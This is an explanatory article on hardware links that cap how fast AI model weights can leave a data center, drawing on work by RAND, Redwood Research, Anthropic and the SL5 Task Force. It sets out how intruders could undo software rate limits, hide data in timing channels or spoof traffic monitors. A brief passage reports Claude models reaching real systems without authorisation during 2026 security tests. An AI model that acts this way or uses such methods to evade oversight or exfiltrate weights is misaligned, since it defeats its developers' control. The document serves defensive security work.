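# Hardware links that cap how fast AI model weights can leave a data center

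## Weight theft over the network and the idea of an outbound cap

An outbound cap is an upper limit on how much data can leave a computer system per second or per day. Security researchers have proposed such caps as a defence for AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In the strictest version, the physical design of the network link sets the limit, so an intruder who controls all the software still cannot raise it. The defence relies on the weights being much larger than the text the models write. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes (trillions of bytes), so a link fast enough to carry the text can still be far too slow for stealing the weights.

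Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, making a model requires vast computing power, a great deal of training data and a stock of algorithmic improvements. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word). The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the model's structure before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The developer cannot monitor, restrict or recall a stolen copy. According to RAND, a leak of this kind had already happened to one leading model, and perhaps to a second.

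Most other secrets are much smaller than model weights. A link that carries one million bits per second, which is slow by current standards, sends a twenty-character password (160 bits) in less than a thousandth of a second. A million lines of source code, at a rough forty bytes a line, take about five minutes on the same link, and one terabyte of weights takes about three months. A speed limit does not protect a password and gives very little protection to emails or code. It also does not protect a model's architecture, which RAND considered small enough for an engineer to carry out of a company in their head.

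Someone who sends a question to a model needs the answer, not the weights, and RAND noted that most work with a model never requires free access to read all of its weights. So a developer can keep the weights in a weight enclave, an isolated set of machines in one facility that are the only ones with direct access to them. The cap restricts only data leaving the enclave, which is called egress or outbound traffic. Questions, software and training data can come in as fast as the operator likes.

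### How long a copy takes

The arithmetic is one division:

time to copy = size of the copy / link rate

Calculating how long a copy takes requires converting units, because engineers give file sizes in bytes and link rates in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a link of 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, written 10 Mbit/s, takes 800,000 seconds, a little over nine days.

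| Link rate | Data out per day | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 10.8 GB | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| 10 Mbit/s | 108 GB | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.08 TB | 22 hours | 9.3 days |

These are the shortest possible times for a copy of a given size, because they assume the thief uses the whole link. In practice, the thief has to share the link with legitimate traffic or displace that traffic, and someone may notice. But the thief may also compress the weights first, which would shorten the transfer. The link rate in the formula must be the total across all outbound connections, because ten 1 Mbit/s links can leak data as fast as one 10 Mbit/s link.

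Rearranged, the formula shows that the data that has left can never exceed the link rate multiplied by the time that has passed. If only 10 GB has gone out over the link, no attack can have stolen more than 10 GB that way. This holds even if nobody detects the theft. A monitoring system must distinguish theft from ordinary traffic, and a skilled attacker tries to make the two look alike. A cap avoids this problem because customers' answers and stolen weights use up the same daily allowance.

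An outbound cap protects model weights by making theft so slow that the copy is no longer worth having when it is complete. It cannot make theft impossible, because any link that carries data will eventually carry a whole model. Even a 1 Mbit/s link lets out almost 4 TB in a year.

### From a blog post to a draft standard

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in February 2024 by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the best-known early treatment of the idea (exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of a system). Greenblatt did not claim to have invented the idea, and RAND had already published an interim report on protecting weights in 2023. His contribution was to work through whether a company could limit uploads tightly enough to stop attackers in full control of its servers from getting the weights out, while still selling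 access to the model.

Greenblatt wanted several independent systems to count the outgoing bytes, using physical splitters on the fibre-optic cables. He suggested making some of the counters by different manufacturing processes in case the usual hardware contained a backdoor. As a last resort, he wanted the upload cables to be "only physically capable of a limited upload rate", so that sending the full weights would take a long time even if the monitoring and every other restriction failed.

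Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that the scheme could cheaply ensure that attackers would have to break the data center's physical security to get the weights, and about a 60% chance that restricting uploads, together with a serious effort to compress the model's output, would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. These are his own guesses, and he wrote that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post. Most of his doubt concerned the ratio between a model's size and the amount of text it sends out over its working life. A cap that leaves room for the text protects the weights only if the text is not vastly larger in total.

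That ratio soon seemed to become less favourable. In later comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) on the forum LessWrong, Greenblatt said the strategy looked "somewhat less compelling" because developers, OpenAI in particular, had turned to smaller models. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion weights. At one byte per weight, that is 100 GB, which would take about nine days to send over a 1 Mbit/s link. But he thought this weakened the strategy only to a limited extent, because such models do much of their work in long chains of reasoning that users don't normally need to receive. A reviewer on the same page expected model sizes to grow again from 2026 and called the post the most underrated AI security post of 2024. Greenblatt replied that many people had probably invented the idea independently and that he had mostly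 popularised it.

RAND's final report, published later in 2024, placed the cap within a scale of five security levels. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop, from amateurs at Security Level 1 (SL1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. Rate limits first appear at SL3, as one of several ways to let a company's own staff work with the weights. Under this option, a researcher may run any code on a server that holds the weights, as long as the server's total output per year stays below, for instance, 1% of the weights' size. RAND's example is an output channel of 400 KB per hour, or about 900 bits per second.

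At SL4 the limit covers every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside world, and it moves into hardware, "e.g., through the use of cables with limited bandwidth". RAND recommended this because defenders at this level should no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the points where security depends on them. It suggested a total of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year, so a full copy would take twenty years. For a one-terabyte model, the limit would be 50 GB a year, or about 13,000 bits per second, slower than a dial-up modem of the mid-1990s. RAND said that setting the figure more accurately would take more research, and it listed physical bandwidth limits among the measures to start work on soon because they might take years to develop.

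RAND reported a "heated debate" about output limits among the specialists it interviewed. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate use, while others thought them both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use. Arithmetic alone doesn't settle the disagreement about traffic, because the answer depends on how much data a working AI company has to send out, and outsiders mostly lack those figures.

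The first public adoption came in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced stricter safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model. These included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which Anthropic described as a way to use the size of the weights to the defender's advantage. Anthropic also reported that setting limits had the side benefit of making its staff find out how data was flowing out of its systems. Security systems can block outbound traffic that looks unusual, and Anthropic said it aimed to set limits low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being detected. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites these controls as an example of a strong guarantee, though Anthropic had not claimed that much for them. They give defenders time to notice a theft, whereas the cable that Greenblatt described and the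 one at RAND's SL4 would still hold the thief back if nobody noticed.

Also in 2025, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, urged the United States government to organise a national effort to make SL5 possible. The long programme it proposed included limits on the throughput of every interface to the weights.

### The SL5 draft and its control on exfiltration

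The most detailed version of the cap comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group within the Institute for Security and Technology that began work in March 2025. The group builds on RAND's five security levels and wants American AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to (SL5 Task Force, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, institute website). Version 0.1 of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), dates from March 2026 and assumes an attacker comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state behind them.

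The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, is where the company develops, trains and internally uses the protected models. It has no connection to any external network, though it can span several sites, including offices, over encrypted links. Inside it are the weight enclaves, which contain every system that needs direct access to the weights, whether for training, fine-tuning, answering queries or research into the model's inner workings. These systems run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run in the wider SL5 Network.

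The cap sits on the boundary of the enclave, so weights that got past it would still be inside a network cut off from the internet. In Greenblatt's arrangement, by contrast, the capped link ultimately serves paying customers outside. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company that uses its models internally to automate its own AI research, and their network has no publicly accessible parts. In their draft, they in effect accept RAND's 2024 conclusion that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states.

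Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Any transfer too large for the cap has to be carried by hand on encrypted physical media. This is a serious obstacle for companies that train one model across several sites, because the machines at each site have to exchange large amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under the rule. They speculate that sites could instead synchronise once a day by physical delivery.

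The cap is in control SC-7(10). The label comes from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency, which titles the control "Prevent Exfiltration". Many of the techniques NIST lists under it depend on recognising something suspicious, such as unusual traffic volumes, hidden messages, or infected machines contacting an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues keep this monitoring and add a physical limit on outbound bandwidth from the enclave. They write that hardware-enforced rate limiting gives fixed ceilings on throughput that prevent the theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected".

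According to the draft, the protected model has to be substantially larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and where it isn't, the company needs other controls. Suppose a 10 TB model has to send out 100 GB a day in normal use. A 10 Mbit/s link is just enough, and a thief using the whole link would need 93 days to copy the model, as the table above shows. If the same work produced 1 TB a day, the link would have to be ten times faster, and the thief would need only nine days. The draft therefore advises companies to keep systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave and to trim outputs before they cross the boundary.

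SC-7(10) sets no numeric limit. Companies are to choose one based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, so that theft is "infeasible within acceptable time scales". An appendix lists specific bandwidth thresholds as an open question. Two years earlier, RAND had left its own 5% figure to further research.

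## Why a rate limit in software can be undone

The SL5 draft calls for the cap to be in hardware, although almost every server, switch and firewall already contains a rate limiter that an administrator can switch on in a few minutes. This kind of limiter consists of a number in the device's memory and code that enforces it. It works well as long as nobody hostile controls the device, but an intruder who does can change the number or stop the code, and the link then runs at full speed.

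When a software rate limit is removed, its protection disappears all at once. One terabyte needs at least nine days to leave through a port limited to 10 Mbit/s. If the port's line rate (the speed at which the hardware transmits) is 100 Gbit/s, which is common inside data centers, removing the limit cuts that time to 80 seconds, provided the rest of the route is as fast. Defenders who expected to have a week to notice the transfer would have little more than a minute.

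### The token bucket

Many rate limiters use a version of the token bucket algorithm. The device keeps a stock of permits, which network engineers call tokens, and each one allows one byte to leave. These are unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model writes.

The administrator sets the refill rate, which is the number of new permits the device adds each second, and the bucket size, which is the largest number it can save up. When a packet (a small parcel of data, usually 1,500 bytes at most) arrives, the device checks whether it has enough permits to cover it. If it does, it subtracts them and sends the packet. If it doesn't, it can drop the packet, which engineers call policing. The sender normally detects the loss, slows down and tries again. Or the device can hold the packet in a queue until enough permits have built up, and drop packets only when the queue is full, which engineers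 call shaping.

Suppose the refill rate is 1.25 million permits per second, which is 10 Mbit/s, and the bucket holds 5 million. A server that has sent nothing for a while, and so has a full bucket, sends a 20 MB file through a 1 Gbit/s port. The first 5 MB leave at the port's full speed, in about 0.04 seconds. The other 15 MB have to wait for new permits, so the whole file takes 12 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds without the limiter.

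The most that can leave in a given time is therefore:

data out = bucket size + refill rate × time

Over a day, a limiter with a 5 MB bucket and a 10 Mbit/s refill rate lets through at most 5 MB plus 108 GB, so the bucket makes almost no difference to someone stealing a terabyte. But if somebody set the bucket to one terabyte, a whole model could leave in a single burst while the refill rate stayed at 10 Mbit/s. An audit therefore has to check both the bucket size and the refill rate.

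An administrator can also limit the total volume of traffic instead of its speed. A daily quota of 108 GB allows as much data per day as a steady 10 Mbit/s, but on a 10 Gbit/s port the whole quota could leave in under 90 seconds. If the counter resets at midnight, a thief could send one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after, moving 216 GB in about three minutes. The long-run total is the same, but the defenders have much less time to react to each day's transfer.

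A speed limit has its own weakness because the operator has to set it for the busiest moment. Suppose a company's legitimate traffic totals 20 GB a day but sometimes peaks at 10 Mbit/s. A 10 Mbit/s limit allows 108 GB a day, so a thief could use the other 88 GB. Adding a quota of 30 GB a day raises the minimum time to copy one terabyte from nine days to 33, so it makes sense to use both. A limit averaged over time falls somewhere between the two. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the company Lucid Computing for checking what AI chips are doing, proposes a cap of 1 Gbit/s averaged over 60 seconds for each group of 72 chips. That would allow a burst of 7.5 GB at the port's full speed.

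### Where the limit can sit

The same rate-limiting algorithm can run in several places between a server and the outside world. How well it protects against weight theft depends on who can change the settings in each place.

| Place | Where the setting is | Who can change it | What an intruder with administrator rights there could alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server operating system | The server's memory and configuration files | Any administrator of the server | The limit, the code behind it and the local logs |
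| Hypervisor | The software that runs the virtual machines, or the cloud provider's control system | The staff who run the platform | The limit on every virtual machine it hosts |
| Programmable network card (DPU) | The card's own memory and storage | Whoever holds the card's credentials; on some cards, the server too | The limit and the card's software |
| Switch | The switch, often with a copy in a central controller | Network staff | The limit, and which ports and routes carry traffic |
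| Firewall | The firewall's rules, often managed centrally | Security staff | The limit and the list of exceptions |
| Fixed-function device | The circuit itself, or fuses that burn once | The manufacturer, or someone who replaces the device | Nothing, if the device really has no way to take updates |
| Physical link | Nowhere: the rate follows from the parts | Someone with access to the building | Nothing |

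The server's operating system is the worst place for a rate limit, because the weights are on the same machine and an intruder with enough control to read them there will often have enough to remove the limit too. In AI clusters, many network cards also copy data directly from one machine's memory to another's without involving the operating system, so a limiter there can't slow that traffic. Limits on single servers can also add up to a high total rate. A thousand servers limited to 10 Mbit/s each can together send 10 Gbit/s, enough for a terabyte in about 13 minutes.

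A hypervisor is the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. Cloud companies commonly limit bandwidth in the hypervisor, and an administrator of a virtual machine can't normally change the limit from inside that machine. An intruder would have to break out of the virtual machine or get into the hypervisor some other way to change it. Stolen credentials for the customer's cloud account might also let a thief get around the limit by starting more machines, each with its own allowance.

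A DPU, or data processing unit, is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. It handles traffic leaving the server and can keep enforcing a limit after an intruder has taken over the server, but it offers little protection if the server can reconfigure the card or if the same password gives access to both.

Switches and firewalls can sit at the boundary of the weight enclave, where everything that leaves passes through one device or a small number of them. This solves the adding-up problem. A different team with different credentials usually manages these devices, so an intruder who has one server's password still needs to gain access to them. But they run software that has flaws and needs updates, and companies often manage many of them from one central system. Whoever controls that system can change all the limits at once or open a route that bypasses the limiter.

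The last two rows of the table differ from the others because no command sent over the network can raise the rate. A fixed-function device may count bytes and drop packets as a switch does, but its logic is in a circuit that nobody can reprogram. A slow physical link has no limiter to remove, because its parts cannot send any faster.

A proposal for a "hardware" mechanism can mean different kinds of device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms built into AI chips, network cards or switches, and notes that some may need only new firmware or drivers, which are software that the hardware loads. This suits the paper's purpose of helping governments and auditors check how companies use AI chips. But if a firmware update can add a limit, another can remove it, unless the device rejects updates from everyone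 an intruder might impersonate.

Open Security Architecture's *SC-49 Hardware-enforced Separation and Policy Enforcement*, a control reproduced from the NIST catalogue, rates enforcement in hardware as stronger than enforcement in software. This ranking is standard security doctrine. The control is about separating systems in general and gives no figure for how much stronger hardware enforcement is.

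A configured boundary can also fail without an intruder. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. That boundary was meant to block internet access entirely, not limit its rate, but both kinds of control depend on somebody entering the right settings and on nobody changing them by mistake.

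### What Anthropic has disclosed about its limits

Anthropic's egress controls are the best-documented case of an AI company limiting outbound traffic to protect weights, but the public documents do not show where they belong in the table. Anthropic's report on its May 2025 ASL-3 safeguards highlights some of more than 100 new security measures and lists egress controls first. It describes most of the highlighted measures as established good practice, but egress controls as "a more unique, experimental control". The report does not give a rate, name a device or identify who can change the setting.

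Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report calls the controls "network-level restrictions" on transfer rates. The phrase suggests a limit outside the servers, perhaps in switches, firewalls or a cloud provider's network, but it could describe either a programmable device or a fixed one. According to the report, Anthropic sells its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. A limit built into the cabling would require those companies to install hardware in their own buildings, so a configured limit seems much more likely for the models running there.

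Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, still lists egress limits among ten controls for weight security, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. The public version of the Risk Report leaves out caveats on six of the ten without identifying the six. Keeping such details from attackers is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have known gaps or judge how strong they are.

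Anthropic's ASL-3 measures are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new methods of their own, and according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's position in August was that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. A limit in a switch or firewall may be enough against a criminal group that has broken into some servers but not the network equipment. It would not be enough against the much stronger intruder that Greenblatt and the SL5 draft assume.

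Anthropic said in the May 2025 report that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, and that limiting egress was helping it prepare. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, includes a plan from February 2026 to simulate isolated networks at a very small scale, with "green lines" for limited remote connections. A green line would be a natural place for a fixed cap, but the plan doesn't specify whether a setting or a physical part would limit the connection.

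In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to deploy systems that run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on the accompanying physical security controls. Those controls matter especially for a hardware cap, because a person who can reach the cable can replace it.

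### Two prototypes from 2026

Some of the most useful public work on limiting traffic in AI data centers is meant to help governments enforce an agreement not to train larger AI models, rather than to protect weights. Those governments would want to check that a company's chips are only answering customers' questions. Training requires servers to exchange far more data with one another than answering questions does, so a cap on the links between servers could allow the answers and make training impractically slow.

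The suspect in this case is the data center's operator, whereas in weight theft the operator is honest and an intruder has taken over the operator's powers. In both cases, someone with administrator rights wants the limiter to fail.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a working version built on two rented servers with two AI chips each. A small program on each server, the monitoring agent, reads the network counters and sends them to a central database every 15 seconds. The design has two alarms, one for traffic above 1 MB per second and one for more than 2 GB in an hour. The inspector supplies the agent and the thresholds, the company installs them, and the inspector looks at the resulting dashboard or reports.

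It helps to measure both speed and volume because the speed alarm can miss a burst that starts and ends between two readings, but the burst's bytes still count towards the hourly total. The hourly alarm is also stricter for steady traffic, since 2 GB an hour is only about 0.56 MB per second, below the speed alarm's threshold of 1 MB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found alarms based on volume much more reliable than alarms based on momentary speed. They also point out that slow sampling would not matter if the 1 MB per second threshold were a hard limit.

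Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried to get past their own system by training a model with DiLoCo, a method in which servers work separately and combine their results only occasionally. Even with 500 training steps between exchanges, each exchange was large enough to trigger the alarm. But this attack changed only the traffic and did not tamper with the monitor. They call their version "trivially spoofable" because the company under inspection runs the monitoring software on its own machines and controls every stage from the counter to the report. They write that an average developer could hide violations without much effort.

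The design thus depends on the operator being honest about almost everything. Attestation, in which a security chip gives cryptographic evidence of what software a machine is running, could strengthen it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that the operator must vouch that nobody has altered the figures and that the agent covers every link between the servers. Attestation helps mainly with the first, because a security chip can't detect an undeclared cable. The prototype monitored only the main network card and the internal connections, leaving out other cards and the management network.

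Loading a model onto the servers also exceeded the 1 MB per second threshold. One suggested remedy is an exception for rare bursts, which is fairly harmless when the concern is training. But if a cap against weight theft allowed model-sized bursts of outbound traffic, a thief could use one to take the weights.

The other prototype comes from the engineering firm Amodo. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it uses DPUs to limit bandwidth at the level of the tray, the unit of a server rack that holds a few AI chips. With the limiter on a DPU, the inspector no longer has to trust the server's operating system, but still has to trust the DPU's software and anyone who can log in to the card or load new firmware. If the operator can do those things, the DPU adds little protection against a determined cheat. If only the inspector holds the credentials and can check the firmware, the operator would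 have to find a flaw in the card or run a cable around it to get past the limit.

To reduce the trust that such devices need, Lucid Computing also suggests that two parties who distrust each other each build a limiter and connect the two in series. All traffic then passes through both, so the lower limit applies and a cheat has to defeat both devices. An AI company could do the same with equipment from two manufacturers, managed by two separate teams, much as Greenblatt wanted byte counters of different makes. Lucid Computing's design also calls for cameras, special enclosures and random inspections, because the limiters can't stop data from leaving over a cable that bypasses both. The company had not yet built the system or tested it against attacks when it published the design.

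### What software does better

Software limits are still worthwhile because a company can have one running within a month. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a simple monitor and limiter take a couple of person-weeks to deploy and need no new equipment. Special hardware has to be designed, bought and installed, and RAND thought physical limits might take years to develop.

Software limits are also easy to correct. A company that has never measured its outbound traffic will probably choose the wrong limit at first. If the limit is too low, staff can raise it in minutes, but a fixed link that is too slow stops legitimate work until somebody replaces it. Anthropic's approach of starting with preliminary limits and tightening them over time would be slow and expensive if every step required new parts. However, an intruder with the same permissions as staff can change a software limit just as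 quickly.

A software limiter can enforce a daily quota, count traffic to each destination separately, and raise an alarm when a count looks odd. A slow wire can do none of this, so a thief could use its full capacity around the clock without setting off an alarm. Companies can make the software limit harder to undo by running it on a device outside the servers, requiring two people to approve any change, and logging each change to a system that the device's administrators can't edit.

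Software and hardware limits also work together. Suppose a company sets a quota of 30 GB a day on a link that physically can't carry more than 10 Mbit/s. An intruder who removes the quota can take 108 GB a day, 3.6 times the quota. On a 100 Gbit/s link, the intruder could take up to 36,000 times the quota.

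## How a link is built so that it cannot run faster

A link that physically can't carry more than 10 Mbit/s gets that limit from its parts, some of which set it more firmly than others. A server in the enclave uses all the parts that matter when it sends one bit out over a serial cable, the kind that used to connect PCs to modems.

The server passes a byte to its serial controller, a small circuit that turns bytes into a stream of bits. On each tick of its quartz-crystal clock, the controller sends the next bit to a driver chip, which puts a voltage on the wire, positive for a 0 and negative for a 1. At the far end, a receiver chip compares the voltage with a threshold. Another controller, with its own crystal, reads the result in the middle of each bit and reassembles the bytes.

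A link can run only as fast as the slowest of its transmitting clock, driver chip, cable and receiver. For security, it also matters whether software can change that slowest part. In the serial port of a classic PC, the crystal ran at 1.8432 MHz, and the controller divided that frequency by 16 and then by a whole number, 1 or higher, that software could choose. The fastest speed was therefore 115,200 bits per second, and no program could raise it. Many newer controllers have faster clocks and can send several million bits per second, so a setting of 115,200 on those is only a software rate limit.

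Ethernet, the usual standard for cabled networks, has a similar weakness. Two Ethernet ports normally negotiate a speed when connected, and a port that can run at 10 Mbit/s can often run at 1 Gbit/s too. A passive part in the cable can lower the speed. *Towards the Forensic Identification and Investigation of Cloud Hosted Servers* (2015) mentions the Throwing Star LAN Tap, an eavesdropping device that deliberately makes both ends fall back to a type of connection it can tap. A pair of capacitors on the wires that gigabit Ethernet needs is enough to do this, but only if both ends follow the standard. A port that was built to support no more than 10 Mbit/s is safer, because a faster port at the other end must slow down to match, and if the two have no speed in common, the link doesn't work.

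The table compares some cheap ways to build a slow link. Speeds for named parts come from the manufacturers' data sheets, and the last two columns are for a link that runs at that speed all day.

| Link | Typical part | Rated speed | Data out per day | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic optical fibre | HFBR-1523 and HFBR-2523 | 40 kbit/s | 0.43 GB | 6.3 years |
| Optocoupler, slow | 6N139 | 100 kbit/s | 1.1 GB | 2.5 years |
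| RS-232 serial | MAX232 | 120 kbit/s | 1.3 GB | 2.1 years |
| RS-485 serial, slow | MAX487 | 250 kbit/s | 2.7 GB | 1 year |
| RS-485 serial, faster | MAX485 | 2.5 Mbit/s | 27 GB | 37 days |
| Optocoupler, fast | 6N137 | 10 Mbit/s | 108 GB | 9.3 days |
| 10 Mbit/s Ethernet | 10BASE-T port | 10 Mbit/s | 108 GB | 9.3 days |
| Low-rate telecoms fibre | 155 Mbit/s transceiver | 155 Mbit/s | 1.7 TB | 14 hours |

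RS-485 is a relative of RS-232 that sends each bit as a voltage difference between two wires, which makes it less sensitive to noise. An optocoupler is a light source and a light detector sealed in one package, so bits cross as light with no electrical connection between the two sides. Data can cross in only one direction because only one side has a light source. The telecoms transceiver is slow for fibre but far too fast for most proposed caps.

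A fixed clock is a better basis for a speed cap than a chip's data-sheet rating. Ordinary crystals keep to their stated frequency within about a hundredth of a percent. A manufacturer that rates a chip at 120 kbit/s promises only that it will work at that speed, and it may well work at twice that. The MAX487 comes closer to having a built-in limit because its makers deliberately slowed its voltage changes to reduce interference, but they don't promise that it will fail above 250 kbit/s.

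### What one serial line carries

Serial controllers usually add a start bit to mark the beginning of each byte and a stop bit to mark its end, so each byte takes ten bits to send. At 115,200 bits per second, the link carries 11,520 bytes per second, or 995 MB per day. At that rate, sending one terabyte takes about two years and nine months.

A serial line from the 1980s could carry 363 GB over a year, about seven times the 50 GB that RAND's SL4 suggestion, the strictest published proposal, would allow for a one-terabyte model.

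A careful designer would base the cap on all 115,200 bits per second, or 1.24 GB per day, rather than on the 995 MB that fits inside the framing. The sender chooses when each byte starts, so it can encode extra data in the gaps between bytes.

### When a slow link could carry more

Most slow links run far below what their cables could carry. Dial-up modems, for example, reached at most 56 kbit/s over telephone wires, but DSL later sent many megabits per second over the same copper because phone companies had put new electronics at both ends.

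In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out the most that a channel can carry:

C = B log2(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz (the width of the frequency range that the channel passes), and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power.

Suppose a link sends 1 Mbit/s through a filter that passes 1 MHz. If the signal has 1,000 times the power of the noise (30 dB), the capacity is 1,000,000 × log2(1,001), or about 10 Mbit/s, which is ten times what the link carries. The existing electronics use only two voltages. A better transmitter could choose among about 32 voltages two million times a second, and a better receiver could tell them apart. Each symbol would then carry five bits, giving about 10 Mbit/s. Reducing the noise until the ratio reached 60 dB would raise the capacity to about 20 Mbit/s.

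A filter limits a link's bandwidth. Without one, a short copper cable passes many megahertz, and an optical fibre passes millions of megahertz. A 10 Mbit/s fibre link is slow only because of the electronics at its ends.

An intruder who controls only the servers' software can't replace the link's electronics, so a slow chip does limit that intruder. But many fast transceivers shape their signals with a small processor, and new firmware could change what they send. A state attacker might also tamper with a chip before the company buys it, or bribe somebody with access to the building. Partly for this reason, Thiergart and colleagues require physically protected cabling for all enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even if it is encrypted.

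A single fixed part can firmly cap a link's speed if all the traffic has to pass through it. If a transmitter can send only one of two voltages, at most a million times a second, no receiver can get more than 1 Mbit/s from it, however sensitive it is. Likewise, a receiver that distinguishes only two values and takes a million readings a second can't pass on more than 1 Mbit/s, whatever the transmitter sends. But the transmitter and receiver usually sit inside servers or switches, which are complicated and need updates. A separate device between them is easier to inspect and guard.

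### A device that re-clocks the signal

The simplest device for capping a link's speed is a few logic chips with their own clock crystal and power supply. It has no processor, network address or port for updates. On each clock tick, it checks whether the incoming voltage is above or below a threshold, then holds its output high or low until the next tick. Nothing else about the input gets through, so the output has only two voltages even if the sender uses 32, and it switches at most once per tick even if the sender switches a hundred times.

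The cap then follows from counting. With a clock of 1 MHz, the device puts out a million symbols per second, each high or low, so a second of output can take 2^1,000,000 different forms. Seeing which of those forms occurred tells the receiver at most a million bits. In general:

maximum data out = clock rate × bits per symbol

A device that could output four voltages would pass two bits per symbol, so the same clock would allow 2 Mbit/s.

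The same counting covers messages hidden in timing. Suppose a serial line sends 1,000 bytes per second, and an intruder delays each byte by one of 16 amounts. Each delay carries four bits (16 = 2⁴), so the intruder gets 4,000 bits per second past a counter that measures only the bytes. Re-clocking removes the exact timing of each change, because the output changes only on a tick. Longer delays still come through as extra highs or lows, but these are already part of the million symbols. The intruder can split the capacity between ordinary data and timing in any way without changing the total.

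CSF Tools' *SC-46* reproduces another control from the NIST catalogue, which covers connections between networks at different security levels. It similarly notes that designers may need physical enforcement to keep out covert channels, but it does not describe a device.

The sender's clock and the re-clocking device's clock will drift apart, so the device will sometimes read a bit twice or miss one. Ordinary serial receivers solve this by checking the line 16 times per bit, but if the device passed on all 16 readings, a 115.2 kbit/s line could carry 1.84 Mbit/s. A better solution is for the device to send its own clock signal to the sender, which keeps the two synchronized. That signal travels into the enclave, so it uses none of the outbound allowance.

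The electronics can also leak information through small analogue variations in the output. If the input changes just as the device reads it, the output may hover between high and low for a few billionths of a second, so designers normally add another stage to let it settle. Fluctuations in the sender's voltage can also reach the output through a shared power supply, but a separate supply and an optocoupler at the input make this much harder. A thief would need sensitive instruments close to the outer end of the cable to use any remaining variations, because the next ordinary switch would remove them.

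A bare re-clocker works for a simple serial line but not for a modern network, which groups its bits into packets. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* discusses devices that sit in a data center's cables and forward the traffic after a deliberate delay. If such a device doesn't recognize where packets begin and end, it can cut them in pieces and cripple the connection. Cankaya proposes building this recognition into hardware, which he thinks could work without any software. He expects users not to notice the added delay, because typical language models take 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

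To cap the speed, the hardware would hold complete packets in a small memory and send them on at a slow, fixed rate. When the memory is full, the hardware would drop packets, as a software limiter does, but no command could change its rate because the output clock comes from a crystal. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, would suit a prototype. For the final device, the company would have to lock the configuration or use a chip that nobody can reprogram. Otherwise an attacker who reached the configuration port could install a faster design.

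How slow the fixed rate has to be depends on its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares Greenblatt's upload limits with limits meant to stop large training runs by slowing the links between groups of AI chips. If the chips need 10 hours to exchange the results of one training step, that may be slow enough to deter such training, but a limit that let a thief copy the weights in 10 hours would clearly be too fast.

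### Fast in, slow out

Only outbound traffic needs a cap, so a company might install a fast link for incoming questions, software and training data beside a slow link for outgoing traffic. Ordinary network software makes this harder because most internet transfers use TCP, a protocol in which the receiver keeps sending the sender acknowledgements of the data that has arrived. The acknowledgements for incoming data have to go out over the slow link.

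A TCP receiver typically sends one acknowledgement for every two full-size packets. On Ethernet, the two packets take up about 3,036 bytes and the acknowledgement takes up 64, the minimum. Outbound acknowledgements therefore amount to about 2% of the inbound volume, or closer to 3% counting the required gaps between packets. Receiving data at 1 Gbit/s means sending more than 20 Mbit/s of acknowledgements.

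A 21 Mbit/s outbound link for TCP acknowledgements would undermine the cap, because an intruder could stop the acknowledgements and use that capacity to send out a terabyte of weights in four and a half days. But a 1 Mbit/s outbound link limits incoming TCP traffic to about 47 Mbit/s, even if the enclave sends no answers, so ten terabytes of training data would take nearly three weeks to arrive.

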